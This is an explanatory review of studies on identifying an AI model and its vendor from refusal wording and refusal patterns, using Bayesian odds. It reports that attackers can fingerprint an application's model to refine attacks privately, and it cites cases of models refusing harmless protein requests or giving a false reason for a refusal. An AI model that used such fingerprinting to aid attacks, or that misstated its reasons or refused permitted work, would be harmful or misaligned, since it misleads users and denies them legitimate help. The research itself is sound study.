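# Does safety training leave a behavioural signature that reveals an AI and its vendor?

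## What would a signature of safety training be?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek train these models to be chat assistants. Safety training is the part of that process that teaches them to decline some requests, avoid some subjects and add warnings to some answers.

The habits differ from one assistant to the next. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a comparison of how models refuse, found little or no apology in about half of the models. If such differences are regular enough, someone reading an unsigned text or chatting with an unnamed system might be able to infer that the source is an AI and which developer trained it. Identifying the source this way is called attribution, and it depends on a behavioural signature, a pattern in outputs that differs more between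 sources than within one source.

Attribution has friendly and hostile uses. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FDLLM*, want to use it to trace misinformation and enforce copyright. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, point out that an attacker who knows which openly available model an application uses can download a copy and perfect an attack on it in private.

### From base model to assistant

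Development starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, as if the page were an exam. All later training is called post-training. Its aims include teaching the model to follow instructions, keep to a style, reason at length and handle dangerous requests.

The leading companies publish few details of this work. The Allen Institute for AI, by contrast, released the data and intermediate versions of Olmo 3 along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the larger model's base training at about 47 days and its post-training at about nine.

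Those nine days covered three kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers until it produces similar answers itself. Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, one labelled better, and shifts probability towards the better one. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which follows a similar recipe, uses a fixed rule to judge success, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older, widely used variant based on human feedback, in which people rank answers and a second model trained on the rankings supplies the scores.

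Safety training is not a separate stage in this scheme. Of the roughly 2.27 million example prompts for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, about 90,000, or 4%, concerned safety. In preference training, the safety data consists of pairs of contrasting answers. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) sampled three of its model's answers to each harmful prompt. When these included both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal became the preferred answer in a pair.

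When a model refuses and how it phrases the refusal can have different origins, which matters for attribution. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that the model assigned low probability to refusals written by people, and that training towards them made it refuse too much and forget other skills. Refusals the model had generated itself caused neither problem. So in that case preference training taught the model which requests to refuse, while the wording came from what the model already tended to write.

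Some developers also write down the behaviour they are aiming for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described one such document, which combined hard rules that no user can override with defaults, such as tone and format, that users and application builders can change. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lists the reasons for refusing under one heading, and warmth and formatting under others. The company said that safety boundaries, personality and the expression of uncertainty often need different training techniques, and that its models did not yet fully match the document. It also stressed that the document covers the model and not the whole product, which includes monitoring and policy enforcement. When one of those outer layers blocks a request, the user gets a service-level refusal, which the model did not write.

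### AI, developer, version

An investigator may want to know whether an AI wrote a text, which vendor's model it was, or which version. In *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) say it is easier to tell AI from human writing than to identify the particular model, and that texts a person and a model wrote together are harder still to attribute.

Versions from one developer are hard to tell apart because they share much of their data and training method. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that identified which of five companies' assistants had written a response 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. On four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, accuracy dropped to 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. Identifying the vendor is not necessarily harder than detecting AI writing, though. Choosing among five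 known assistants that have all answered the same prompts may well be easier than separating every sort of human writer from every sort of AI.

Safety training could make it easier to tell that an AI wrote a text but harder to tell which company's AI it was. This would happen if every developer taught much the same cautions. The cautions can point to a company only if developers teach different ones, or teach the same ones in different words.

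### What counts as a signature

Pasquini and colleagues wanted questions that would expose the model behind an application. They defined a good question as one whose answers differ as much as possible, on average, between model versions and as little as possible between different set-ups of the same version. Any measure of the distance between two answers can be used. The set-ups vary in the random sampling that picks each word, in the system prompt (the instructions an application's operator gives the model before the user's message), and in added machinery such as document search.

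A question can meet one requirement and fail the other. Every model consistently gives the same answer to "What is two plus two?", so the question doesn't distinguish between them. A request for a short story gets different stories from different models, but also from the same model asked twice.

Fu and colleagues define a fingerprint as a function of the whole probability distribution from which a model draws its answers. Nobody outside the company sees that distribution, so investigators must estimate it from samples, and a single text is only one sample. Sun and colleagues measured shared vocabulary on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that answers from two different assistants to the same prompt scored 0.50 on average, while two answers from the same assistant scored 0.66. That difference is real but too small to support a judgment from one short reply.

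Their results on stability are more encouraging, because sampling settings barely change the pattern. When they tried to tell apart texts that one model had produced under different sampling methods, their best accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 50% by chance. System prompts are a more serious threat to the pattern, since an operator can use one to change a model's tone, its role and the subjects it will discuss.

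A pattern can pass both tests without coming from safety training, so a signature of safety training must also be caused by it. This is the hardest requirement to check. Sun and colleagues could identify which of four base models had written a text 87.3% of the time. These models had gone through no post-training, so some signature exists before safety training. They could also separate the base and finished versions of one Qwen model with 96.8% accuracy, which shows that post-training changes the text substantially but not which part of post-training causes the change.

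Even a difference in refusals does not prove that safety training caused it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two branches of a model that differed only in the last stretch of pretraining, where one received ordinary web text and the other received safety material. Their refusal of harmful prompts diverged even though both then went through identical post-training. It also diverged when the later training consisted of arithmetic puzzles. Similarly, the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 after the team ran the last stage of training for longer, on data covering mathematics, code, instruction-following and general chat.

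The cleanest test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in their safety data. Ettinger and colleagues did something close to this while choosing their training mix, adding up to 100,000 safety examples to a set of 100,000 reasoning examples. The model's score on mathematics hardly changed (74.6 to 74.2), but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, rose from 19.0 to 33.0. The safety examples had apparently taught it a conversational manner as well as caution. The test measured how good the answers were, not whether the model had become easier to recognise. Still, any such experiment will have difficulty separating the two lessons, because the examples that teach a model what to decline are also written in a particular style.

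### The Federalist Papers

Authorship attribution is much older than language models, and its standard example is the Federalist Papers. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published these essays anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. The lists of authors left by Hamilton and Madison disagree about twelve of the 77 essays printed in newspapers. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, tried to determine who wrote those twelve by counting words.

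Filler words, which writers choose without thinking, distinguished Hamilton's Federalist essays from Madison's. Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand. Sentence length didn't help, since Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words in the undisputed essays and Madison's 34.59. Words with a strong meaning didn't help either, because how often a man writes "war" depends on whether he is discussing armies or elections.

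By this standard, refusals are problematic evidence. They resemble "war" more than "upon", because their frequency depends first on what people ask. Comparing two models' refusal rates means little unless both received the same prompts.

To turn counts into a verdict, Mosteller and Wallace used Bayes' rule in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are those an investigator would give before looking at the text. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if one author wrote the text than if the other did. In their worked example, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, and a 2,000-word essay contains it four times. If each man uses the word at random at his usual rate, the probability of exactly four uses is 0.00158 for Hamilton and 0.0153 for Madison, a ratio of about 10 in Madison's favour. A reader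 who started with even odds should now put them at about 10 to 1 for Madison. One who started at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should still favour Hamilton by about 100 to 1.

The full analysis multiplied the ratios for 30 words and favoured Madison for all twelve essays, though the odds for No. 55 were only 80 to 1. Under one set of assumptions, the method also attributed all 98 papers of known authorship correctly, but those same papers had supplied the word rates.

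Mosteller and Wallace's odds depended heavily on how much variation they allowed within each author. For one Hamilton paper, letting his word rates vary from one piece of writing to the next, instead of holding them fixed, cut the odds by a factor of about 22,000. Anyone who studies a model under one system prompt and assumes that it writes that way everywhere makes the same mistake of ignoring variation. Mosteller and Wallace also thought even thousands to one was perhaps too strong, because Madison might have heavily revised Hamilton's drafts or someone might have made an error in the calculations.

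### Where a model is unlike an author

Huang and colleagues note that human writing style shifts with genre, topic and time, but the Federalist method still worked on essays from across a quarter of a century. A developer, by contrast, can replace a model within months and keep the product's name. One model also serves many users at once, in applications whose operators may have given it different names and personas. "The author" might therefore mean the developer, the model version, or the version as one operator has configured it.

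Models also learn directly from each other's writing. DeepSeek's R1 model wrote the answers to the safety prompts in the Olmo 3 reasoning data, and an Alibaba model wrote many of the mathematical solutions. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out mentions of other developers, but the remaining text may still have the style of the model that wrote it. A trait that looks like one company's signature may therefore have come from another company's model.

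An investigator can collect more text from a model when needed, which is an advantage over studying a historical author. Mosteller and Wallace had about 94,000 words by Hamilton and could not get more, while Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 responses from each model. But a model may give nearly the same refusal many times, and an analyst who counts each copy as independent evidence will overstate the odds.

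### Candidates, questions and errors

The Federalist dispute was a closed-set problem because the true author was one of two known men. In an open-set problem, the source may be none of the known candidates, such as a new or privately modified model. A method that always picks a name from its list will be wrong in that case. Pasquini and colleagues built tools for both situations. Their closed-set classifier chooses among 42 model versions. Their open-set tool converts a system's answers into a string of numbers, which an investigator can store and compare with those in a growing collection.

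Both tools rely on active identification, in which the investigator puts chosen questions to a live system. Passive identification judges a text as found. The difference matters a lot for safety habits. An active investigator can provoke a refusal, but a recipe or a business email will rarely contain one, so a passive reader may have no evidence to examine.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, and it should be compared with what guessing would achieve. Sun and colleagues' 59.8% for four sizes of Qwen is a substantial result because guessing would achieve about 25%, but their 59.6% for two sampling methods is close to failure because guessing would achieve about 50%. Accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of error a test makes. The false positive rate is the share of texts from other sources that a test wrongly assigns to the source in question. For a test that detects AI writing,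 this could be the share of human essays it labels as AI-written.

Even a low false positive rate can produce many false accusations when the thing being detected is rare. Suppose an AI wrote 100 of 10,000 student essays, and a detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It then accuses 99 honest students along with the 90 who used AI. In odds form, prior odds of 1 to 99 times a likelihood ratio of 90 give posterior odds of 90 to 99, so a flagged essay is still slightly more likely to be the student's own work.

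## Do developers' models refuse in different words?

Developers' models do refuse in different words, and a few of the differences are large enough to notice in a single reply. The most detailed measurements are in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, for which Ruoxuan Li, Pinqiao Wang and two colleagues sent the same 200 harmful requests to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Alibaba. It is less clear how much the differences depend on the developer and how much on the model version or the kind of request.

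### Sorting 3,200 replies

Of the 200 requests, 132 came from SORRY-Bench, a test set of requests that models ought to refuse, and 68 came from a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. The requests covered 14 kinds of harm, including violent crime, defamation and copyright infringement, with at least ten requests for each. Only 12 of the 16 models are distinct, because four appear twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

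Li and colleagues labelled each reply at three levels, the first being whether it delivered all, part or none of what the user asked for. They judged this by what the reply contained, so a model that announced a refusal and then helped anyway counted as complying. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partly in 4%. Another 2% were service-level refusals, with no wording to study. The remaining 77%, or 2,461 replies, were refusals in the model's own words.

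The next level was the reason the model stated:

- **None.** The model declines and leaves it there ("I can't help with that"). These bare refusals made up 23% of the total.
- **Incapacity.** The model says it lacks the access, knowledge or human nature that the task needs (under 1%).
- **Policy.** The model points to its guidelines or programming (6%).
- **Ethics.** The model says that the request is harmful, illegal or wrong (70%).

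Policy and ethical reasons can overlap, since companies base their policies partly on ethics. The label depended on whether the reply attributed the refusal to the developer's rules or to the request itself. The phrase "As an AI" didn't count as a reason on its own. If a reply gave several reasons, the label was based on the one closest to the refusing phrase.

The last level was form. An explicit refusal directly negates the request, while an implicit one leaves the user to infer it from a phrase such as "I don't feel comfortable". Either kind could be accompanied by eleven further features, such as apologies, expressions of empathy, negative judgements of the request, offers of other help, other help actually given, and mentions of the model's role or of its being an AI. One of the eleven, hedging, appeared in no model's refusals.

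Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies to test the labelling scheme. They agreed perfectly on actions and reasons, and their agreement on form averaged 0.953 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5.5 then labelled the full set. It scored 0.860 on reasons and 0.925 on apologies against the final human labels, but only 0.708 on mentions of the model's role and 0.605 on help carried out. The apology rates are therefore more reliable than some of the others.

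The researchers also repeated the collection three months later with 13 of the models and 262 requests, 124 of them new. The rank correlation between the two sets of feature rates was .977, where 1 means an identical ordering. This makes the result look slightly stronger than it is. Almost every model refuses explicitly and none hedges, so the two orderings would look similar even if the models hardly differed. The average change in a rate, 3.4 percentage points, is more informative because many gaps between models are far larger.

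### What stood out

For seven of the models without step-by-step reasoning, the table shows the share of each model's refusals that Li and colleagues found to have each feature.

| Model | No reason | Apology | Negative judgement | Help offered | Help carried out | Role or AI status | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 94% | 4% | 4% | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 4% | 61% | 85% | 39% | 0% | 2% |
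| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 1% | 82% | 71% | 44% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 4% | 91% | 13% | 67% | 68% | 5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 10% | 25% | 78% | 56% | 33% | 3% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 0% | 10% | 40% | 5% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 61% | 72% | 52% | 45% | 10% | 22% |

GPT-4o apologised in 94% of its refusals and gave no reason in 92%. Of the refusals without a reason, 72% were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Llama 3.1 70B used nearly the same sentence without the apology, so an investigator could often tell these two models apart by checking for the word "sorry".

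*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes using such stock phrases to identify refusals. The researchers compiled a list of refusal phrases for each model from the replies that recurred most often. Searching for those phrases was enough to classify about 72% of all responses as full refusals.

Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned its role or the fact that it is an AI in 68% of refusals, while no other model did so in more than 10%. It also tended to go straight into some safer form of help, where other models only offered it. Alibaba's Qwen3 models refused implicitly in 22 to 34% of cases. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 20%, and no other model exceeded 10%.

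Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals. That rate would distinguish it from GPT-4o, but not from GPT-5.3, which gave them in 87%. Ethical reasons are close to standard among recent models, so they are weak evidence of which one wrote a refusal.

### Naming a model from one refusal

These rates can go directly into the odds calculation that Mosteller and Wallace used on the Federalist Papers. Every rate comes from Li and colleagues' table, but they didn't try to identify models, so the calculations here are not theirs.

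Suppose a refusal came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3, Grok 4.20 or Qwen3-32B, each without step-by-step reasoning, and that all five were equally likely beforehand. A method called naive Bayes gives the probability that each model wrote it. For each model, the method multiplies the probabilities of the features seen in the refusal, then divides that product by the sum of all five products. It is "naive" because it treats the features as independent of each other.

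The table gives GPT-5.3 a rate of 0% for mentioning its role, but the calculation uses 0.5%. Multiplying by zero would rule the model out whatever the other evidence, and finding no mentions in 175 refusals doesn't prove that it never does so.

Take a refusal that contains no apology, mentions that the writer is an AI and carries out some alternative help:

| Model | No apology × AI status × help carried out | Product | Probability |
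|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 × 0.68 × 0.67 | 0.4374 | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 × 0.10 × 0.45 | 0.0176 | 3.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.75 × 0.03 × 0.33 | 0.0074 | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.44 | 0.0044 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.96 × 0.005 × 0.39 | 0.0019 | 0.4% |

Nearly all of this comes from the mention of AI status. Now take a more ordinary refusal, with no apology, a negative judgement of the request, an offer of other help and no mention of AI status:

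| Model | No apology × negative judgement × help offered × no AI status | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.99 × 0.82 × 0.71 × 0.99 | 0.5706 | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.96 × 0.61 × 0.85 × 0.995 | 0.4953 | 31.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.75 × 0.78 × 0.56 × 0.97 | 0.3178 | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 × 0.72 × 0.52 × 0.90 | 0.1314 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 × 0.91 × 0.13 × 0.32 | 0.0363 | 2.3% |

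Opus is the best guess here, but it is more likely wrong than right. We can infer little from the refusal except that Gemini and Qwen are unlikely.

More refusals would help. Suppose an investigator has 20 refusals from one system, which is either Opus or GPT-5.3, and 16 of them contain a negative judgement. The likelihood ratio from that feature alone is (0.82/0.61)¹⁶ × (0.18/0.39)⁴, or about 5 to 1 in favour of Opus, which is useful evidence but well short of proof.

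All these figures probably overstate the certainty, because the features are not independent. For instance, a model that gives alternative help has less need to offer it. The subject of the request also affects several features at once. Apologies and empathy were most common in replies about suicide and self-harm, where negative judgements fell to around 40%. An investigator who saw only refusals on that subject would be comparing them with rates from a different mix of requests.

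Even the published rates don't come from perfectly matched requests, because each model's rates cover only the requests it refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 110 of the 200 requests, and the smaller Llama model refused 183. Gemini refused 17% of the defamation requests and GPT-5.3 refused 83%, so defamation contributes much more to GPT-5.3's averages.

Restricting the answer to five candidates also makes the method look more reliable than it is. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023), an early study of ChatGPT, reports that when ChatGPT refused, it often apologised, cited OpenAI's policies and mentioned that it was an AI language model. A reader who learned from the table that mentions of AI status point to Google would misread an old ChatGPT transcript.

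### Developer or version?

The tables above list individual model versions, and a pattern in one version may not appear in its developer's other models. Google and xAI each had only one model among the 16, so the data cannot show whether a pattern in Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals is common to Google's models.

Li and colleagues tested several OpenAI models, which refuse in sharply different ways. They compare two models by averaging the gap between their rates over all 13 features of form. The two sizes of Llama 3.1 differ by 2.4 percentage points on this measure, and the two sizes of Qwen3 by 8.7. Turning reasoning on or off changes the rates by 2.0 points on average. Applying the same measure to other pairs in their table gives 6.4 points between GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, 9.4 between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5, and 25.0 between GPT-5.3 and GPT-4o. By this measure, GPT-5.3 refuses more like a competitor's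 model than like either older OpenAI model. Much of the gap comes from apologies, which newer models have largely dropped.

A larger set of models gives more support to the idea of a company style. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models from 13 vendors in scripted conversations where a user pushes for something over four messages. Some users want a document the model should not write, such as a doctor's note for a sick day they didn't take. Others insist that 5 × 9 is 54, or want approval for a plan to quit work and trade shares. Six AI coders recorded whether each model held its position and how. Every model had the same system prompt, which asked for brief, plain prose.

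Google's ten models held their position while citing their own rules or AI nature in 37% of conversations, compared with 2% for OpenAI's models and an average of 12% for all models. This fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.3, even though the requests and coding scheme were different. So the habit does seem to be characteristic of Google's models, although their average rate is well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 68%.

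Parikh then wrote six new scenes and registered predictions before running them. In the three scenes that asked for a document the model should refuse to write, Google's models cited themselves in 22% of conversations against an average of 9%, a difference that barely reached statistical significance. No single scene showed a clear difference between vendors. Self-citation is also the least reliable of the codes behind the vendor findings, with a kappa of 0.54 between human and machine labels. However, a simple text search for self-references ranked the models similarly.

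The scenes were much better at separating Anthropic from OpenAI. In the new scenes, Anthropic's models held firm while warning of the consequences in 80% of conversations, and OpenAI's did so in 28%. One such warning would favour Anthropic over OpenAI by almost 3 to 1, if the conversation resembled these scenes. Anthropic's models named the user's feelings in 78% of conversations and OpenAI's in 42%. Part of the gap in warnings arises because OpenAI's models gave way more often, in 38% of conversations against 7%, and so had fewer chances to hold firm and warn. But vendors still differed on both habits when Parikh counted only conversations in which the model held firm.

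Replies to a user who is upset or making a bad decision may therefore show more of a company's style than replies to one who asks how to make a weapon. In several scenes the model only declines to agree, so these replies are often not refusals in the usual sense. The difference still matters for attribution, because an investigator who can choose the questions doesn't have to choose harmful ones.

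### Refusals of harmless requests

Models also refuse harmless requests, and the reasons they give then look different. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model to repeat Wikipedia passages about social issues. Refusals were rare, ranging from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1 cited the passage's length in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. GPT-5's refusals more often cited demeaning stereotypes, claims it couldn't verify or possible defamation. Length is closest to what Li and colleagues call incapacity, which accounted for under 1% of refusals in their study. The mix of reasons thus depends heavily on the request, so rates from harmful prompts would be a poor guide to which model refused a harmless one.

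The stated reason for a refusal may not be the real one. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 refused to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs on the grounds that it was too long, but repeated longer articles in more than 380 cases. This hardly matters for attribution, because a false excuse identifies a model as well as a true one if the model uses it regularly and others don't.

### Where the wording comes from

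Some of the differences match what developers have asked for. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's rule on refusals called for about one sentence, with a brief apology and a statement that the model can't comply, and no preaching or comments about the assistant itself. OpenAI's GPT models did well on this rule, and most other models did poorly. Claude models followed OpenAI's rules overall more closely than GPT models did, but failed this one because many of their refusals were long and could seem judgmental.

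GPT-4o's stock refusal matches the rule almost exactly, but GPT-5.3's refusals depart from it, since 61% include a negative judgement of the request and only 4% include an apology. A written rule can explain a company's refusal style for a while without determining the style of its later models.

A match between a rule and a model's behaviour is only a correlation. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, come closer to showing cause, because they trained copies of the same base model on safety examples that differed only in structure. They split each of 256 refusals into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and an explanation of the danger. One copy learned from both parts, and another from the explanations alone. Both copies also trained on the same 1,024 general examples, with the same settings.

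When asked how to blow up a house, the Llama 3.1 copy trained on both parts apologised and said it could not provide the information. The copy trained on explanations alone warned that this was illegal and dangerous but never explicitly refused. The scheme in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* would class the first reply as an explicit refusal with an apology and the second as an implicit refusal with a negative judgement, so an investigator might easily attribute them to different companies. Kim and Kim published sample replies and did not count features of wording, but the samples show that a small change in safety data can change how a model refuses.

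It also changed which requests the models refused. The copy trained on both parts declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. It helped with 39% of one set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, while the copy trained on explanations alone helped with 71%. Both helped with about 2% of one set of harmful requests. The same examples therefore partly shape both how a model words a refusal and whether it refuses, so a developer who edits one may shift the other.

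The wording of a refusal does not always come from safety examples, as the self-generated refusals in *Index SLM Technical Report* showed. A finished text also doesn't reveal where its style came from.

### Classifiers trained on refusals

A direct test would be to train a classifier to identify the developer from refusals alone, but no published study appears to have done this. Several groups have trained classifiers on refusals for other purposes. The classifier in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* separates refusals from compliant answers, and those in *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) detect refusals and sort them by type. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies models from refusal alone, but its main evidence is the pattern of activity inside the model, which a reader of the text can't see.

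Pasquini and colleagues came closest to answering this question. They compare refusals to the error messages that security researchers use to recognise an operating system, and expect refusals to stay much the same under different system prompts. Their most effective questions for identifying a model included requests that provoke a refusal and questions about the model's identity. When an application disguised its answers to both kinds, their tool's accuracy fell by more than half. They give no separate figure for refusals, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from disguising them.

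Safety measures can also make models harder to identify. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of identification methods, lists refusal policies among the things that disturb a behavioural fingerprint. If several models decline a question in the same short sentence, the refusal hides the differences that their answers would have shown.

A fair test of a refusal classifier would have to use model versions that were left out of its training data. A classifier trained on GPT-4o's refusals would learn to identify OpenAI by an apology with no explanation, and would do badly on GPT-5.3. Testing it on new refusals from GPT-4o would not reveal the problem.

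## Do the subjects a model avoids reveal who made or runs it?

Models differ in which requests they refuse, as well as in how they word their refusals. Some of these differences are very large, and a few match a developer or a country closely enough to help with attribution. Attribution is still difficult because a refusal comes from a whole service, and the model is only one part of it.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) separates global censorship, such as the general refusal to explain how to make explosives, from local censorship, which one model applies and a set of comparison models does not. Only local censorship can help to show whose model is answering, because nearly every assistant avoids the globally censored subjects.

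### Nineteen models, the same biology questions

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design, where researchers use computers to plan new proteins. The requests came in 47 sets of three, with the same task but a different target in each request. The first target was a human protein with no known security risk, the second came from a serious pathogen such as tuberculosis, and the third was a toxin or came from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. If a model helps with the first request and refuses the third, the target is the likely reason.

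Each model received every request five times, with the same short system prompt, and AI judges sorted the replies. The table gives strict refusals for ten of the models. These include open refusals and deflections, but not partial answers with caveats.

| Model | Human protein | Serious pathogen | Toxin or controlled organism | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
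| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
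| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The overall rates run from 0.1% to 94.6%. One passage in the paper gives 0.6% to 94.9%, apparently from a slightly different count.

After adjusting for the task and the level of risk, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal were 21 times higher on Anthropic's service than on the others. The estimate is imprecise because the comparison included only 18 models, and their more cautious calculation gives a range of about 6 to 78. It also treats all the other companies as one group. Those companies showed no consistent level of caution, and OpenAI's two models are 45 points apart.

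To judge how strongly a refusal points to Anthropic, an investigator needs the likelihood ratio, not the odds ratio of 21. The likelihood ratio here is the refusal rate of Anthropic's models divided by that of the rest. For the most dangerous targets the rates were 100% and 25.2%, so a refusal is about four times as likely from an Anthropic model as from one of the others. An answer is far more informative, because the four Claude models in the study refused all of the roughly 940 such requests. A system that answers one is therefore very unlikely to be any of those models on that service.

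The developer's country did not predict refusal. On the harmless human proteins, the median refusal rate was 4.3% for American models and 1.5% for Asian ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.393). With so few models, the test would have missed a moderate effect. Still, two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, are at opposite ends of the table.

### Which requests, not how many

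Because two models can refuse equally often but refuse different things, Weidener and colleagues recorded which of the 141 requests each model refused, measured how closely each pair of models agreed, and grouped the most similar ones. One group contained the four Claude models, Kimi K2.6, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The other contained the remaining 11 models, including GPT-5.5, so the method separated OpenAI's two models. The groups mostly reflect how sharply a model reacts to risk, which doesn't seem to be consistent across a developer's models.

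DeepSeek R1 stood out because its pattern of refusals was slightly opposite to Claude's. R1's refusals were concentrated in requests for data-processing scripts, whereas Claude was most reluctant to help design proteins. This contrast is tentative because R1 refused only 0.3% of the time by the strict measure, about two replies in 705, so the comparison must also include replies that the judges classed as empty or unusable.

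More data supports the contrast between Claude and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused 47 to 48% of scripting requests, and GPT-5.5 refused 97%. If an application runs on one of these models, answering a scripting request favours the Claude models by about 17 to 1, while a refusal favours GPT-5.5 by only 2 to 1.

Versions are harder to tell apart. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 gave different verdicts in 6 of 703 paired trials, so an investigator could not distinguish them by their refusals. Opus 4.7 still refused everything Opus 4.6 had refused, plus 23 more requests, 21 of them about harmless human proteins. Someone who had learned to recognise Anthropic's service from Opus 4.6's refusals would have had to learn a new pattern for Opus 4.7.

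### Political subjects

A developer's country matters much more when the subject is politics. Chinese rules issued in 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and services that can sway public opinion must complete a security assessment before release. Competing companies therefore share a reason to avoid the same subjects.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in 100 separate conversations each. They covered events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

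By these figures, DeepSeek is at least 13 times as likely to refuse such a question as any of the American models. An answer is weak evidence, because DeepSeek also answered most of the questions. A refusal is stronger evidence, the opposite of the biology result. But even a refusal points to a group of developers more than to one company, and that group varies widely, with a 50-point gap between BaiChuan and ChatGLM.

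Chinese models might refuse because their training data contains less about these events, since censors have removed much of the relevant Chinese text from the internet. Pan and Xu checked this by asking the same questions in English. Refusals became less common, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that they were not just worse at answering. ChatGLM refused least, perhaps because it predates the 2023 rules or because it has academic origins. Pan and Xu stress that their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

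Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in different countries, changing only the names of the cities and the word for the government.

| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% refused | 24.0% refused | 28.5% refused |
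| Four American models | 22.9% refused | 0.0% refused | 0.3% refused |

Moonshot's Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When asked about Chinese cities, it refused and directed the user to official channels.

Matched requests like these help an investigator rule out a general instruction to avoid politics. The operator of an application can give any model that instruction, but it would also block the Canadian petition. A system that helps with the Canadian petition but refuses the Chinese one has a more specific restriction. It need not be a Chinese model, because the American models were also more reluctant about China, and a refusal of the Chinese version favours a Chinese developer by only about 4 to 1.

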